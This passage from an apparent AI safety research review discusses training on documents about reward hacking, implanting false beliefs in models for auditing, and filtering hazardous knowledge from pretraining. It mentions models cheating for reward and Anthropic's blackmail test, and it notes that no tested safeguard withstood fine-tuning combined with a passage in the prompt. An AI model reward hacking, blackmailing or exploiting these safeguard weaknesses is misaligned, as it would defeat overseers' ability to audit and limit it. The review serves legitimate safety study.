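The documents might also change behaviour directly, without changing what the model believes about the grader. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat for reward, without giving examples of it, can make a model cheat more or less often. Højmark and colleagues reduced this risk by describing only preferences and matching the amount of text about each party. They did not broadly compare the models before and after training to look for other changes.

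Training a new copy of a model for every false claim is expensive. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a single model that believes whatever appears between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in the tags before the documents about it. They tested the model on new facts and counted a success only if it acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But the model gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact.

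When Sutradhar and Roger tried the method on scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, it did not clearly work better than putting the same claim in an ordinary prompt. They think this is because small models often act as if they believe such claims anyway. They also say that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a claim about its own situation or is just going along with it. An auditor who can't tell the difference may be measuring the model's willingness to go along with a claim rather than its belief in it.

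### Deleting what a model should not know

If a company cannot be sure what a model is trying to do, it may want to limit what the model is able to do. One way is to remove text about a dangerous subject before pretraining. This works under three assumptions:

1. The company finds and removes the texts that state the dangerous knowledge.
2. The model can't reconstruct that knowledge from the texts that remain.
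3. Nobody supplies it to the model later.

Treutlein and colleagues' models identified Paris from distances alone, which casts doubt on the assumption that a model cannot reconstruct what its training data leaves out. The most encouraging evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on certain hazardous topics in biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a second model to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed.

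When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer on its own, they did no better than guessing on questions about the hazardous topics. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The answers were tested separately because models can often guess the right one from a list of options. Always picking the longest answer in the original multiple-choice test would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for picking at random.

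The filtered models also held up well against 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text covering the missing material. That is more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

Differences in training data may explain why these results seem to conflict with the city experiment. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models about 5,000 clues to each city, and the models already knew a great deal about Paris. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, which probably took out many clues and much of the background knowledge as well as the direct statements. A company that deleted only the sentences stating a dangerous fact would get much less protection. Larger models might also infer more from the same remaining text, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend studying how filtering works at different model sizes.

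The assumption that nobody supplies the knowledge later is clearly false for many uses. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, as expected from the comparisons between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of a chosen subject breaks down, made models much worse at using such passages. But no safeguard the researchers tested withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt. This weakness matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps the weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied passages, by giving it access to a database of sensitive material only when a trusted user needs it.

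O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents with false information about the filtered topics. This gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess. They had also rewritten each document separately, so the false claims were probably inconsistent with one another. The result would then fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that contradictions make models less likely to take up a claim.

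Filtering training data seems to work better for limiting what a model knows than for changing how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suggest that models learn a precise scientific fact from a few documents, but need no specialised knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request. Tice and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since their models made fewer bad choices after training on text about well-behaved AIs than after training on data with most discussion of AI filtered out.
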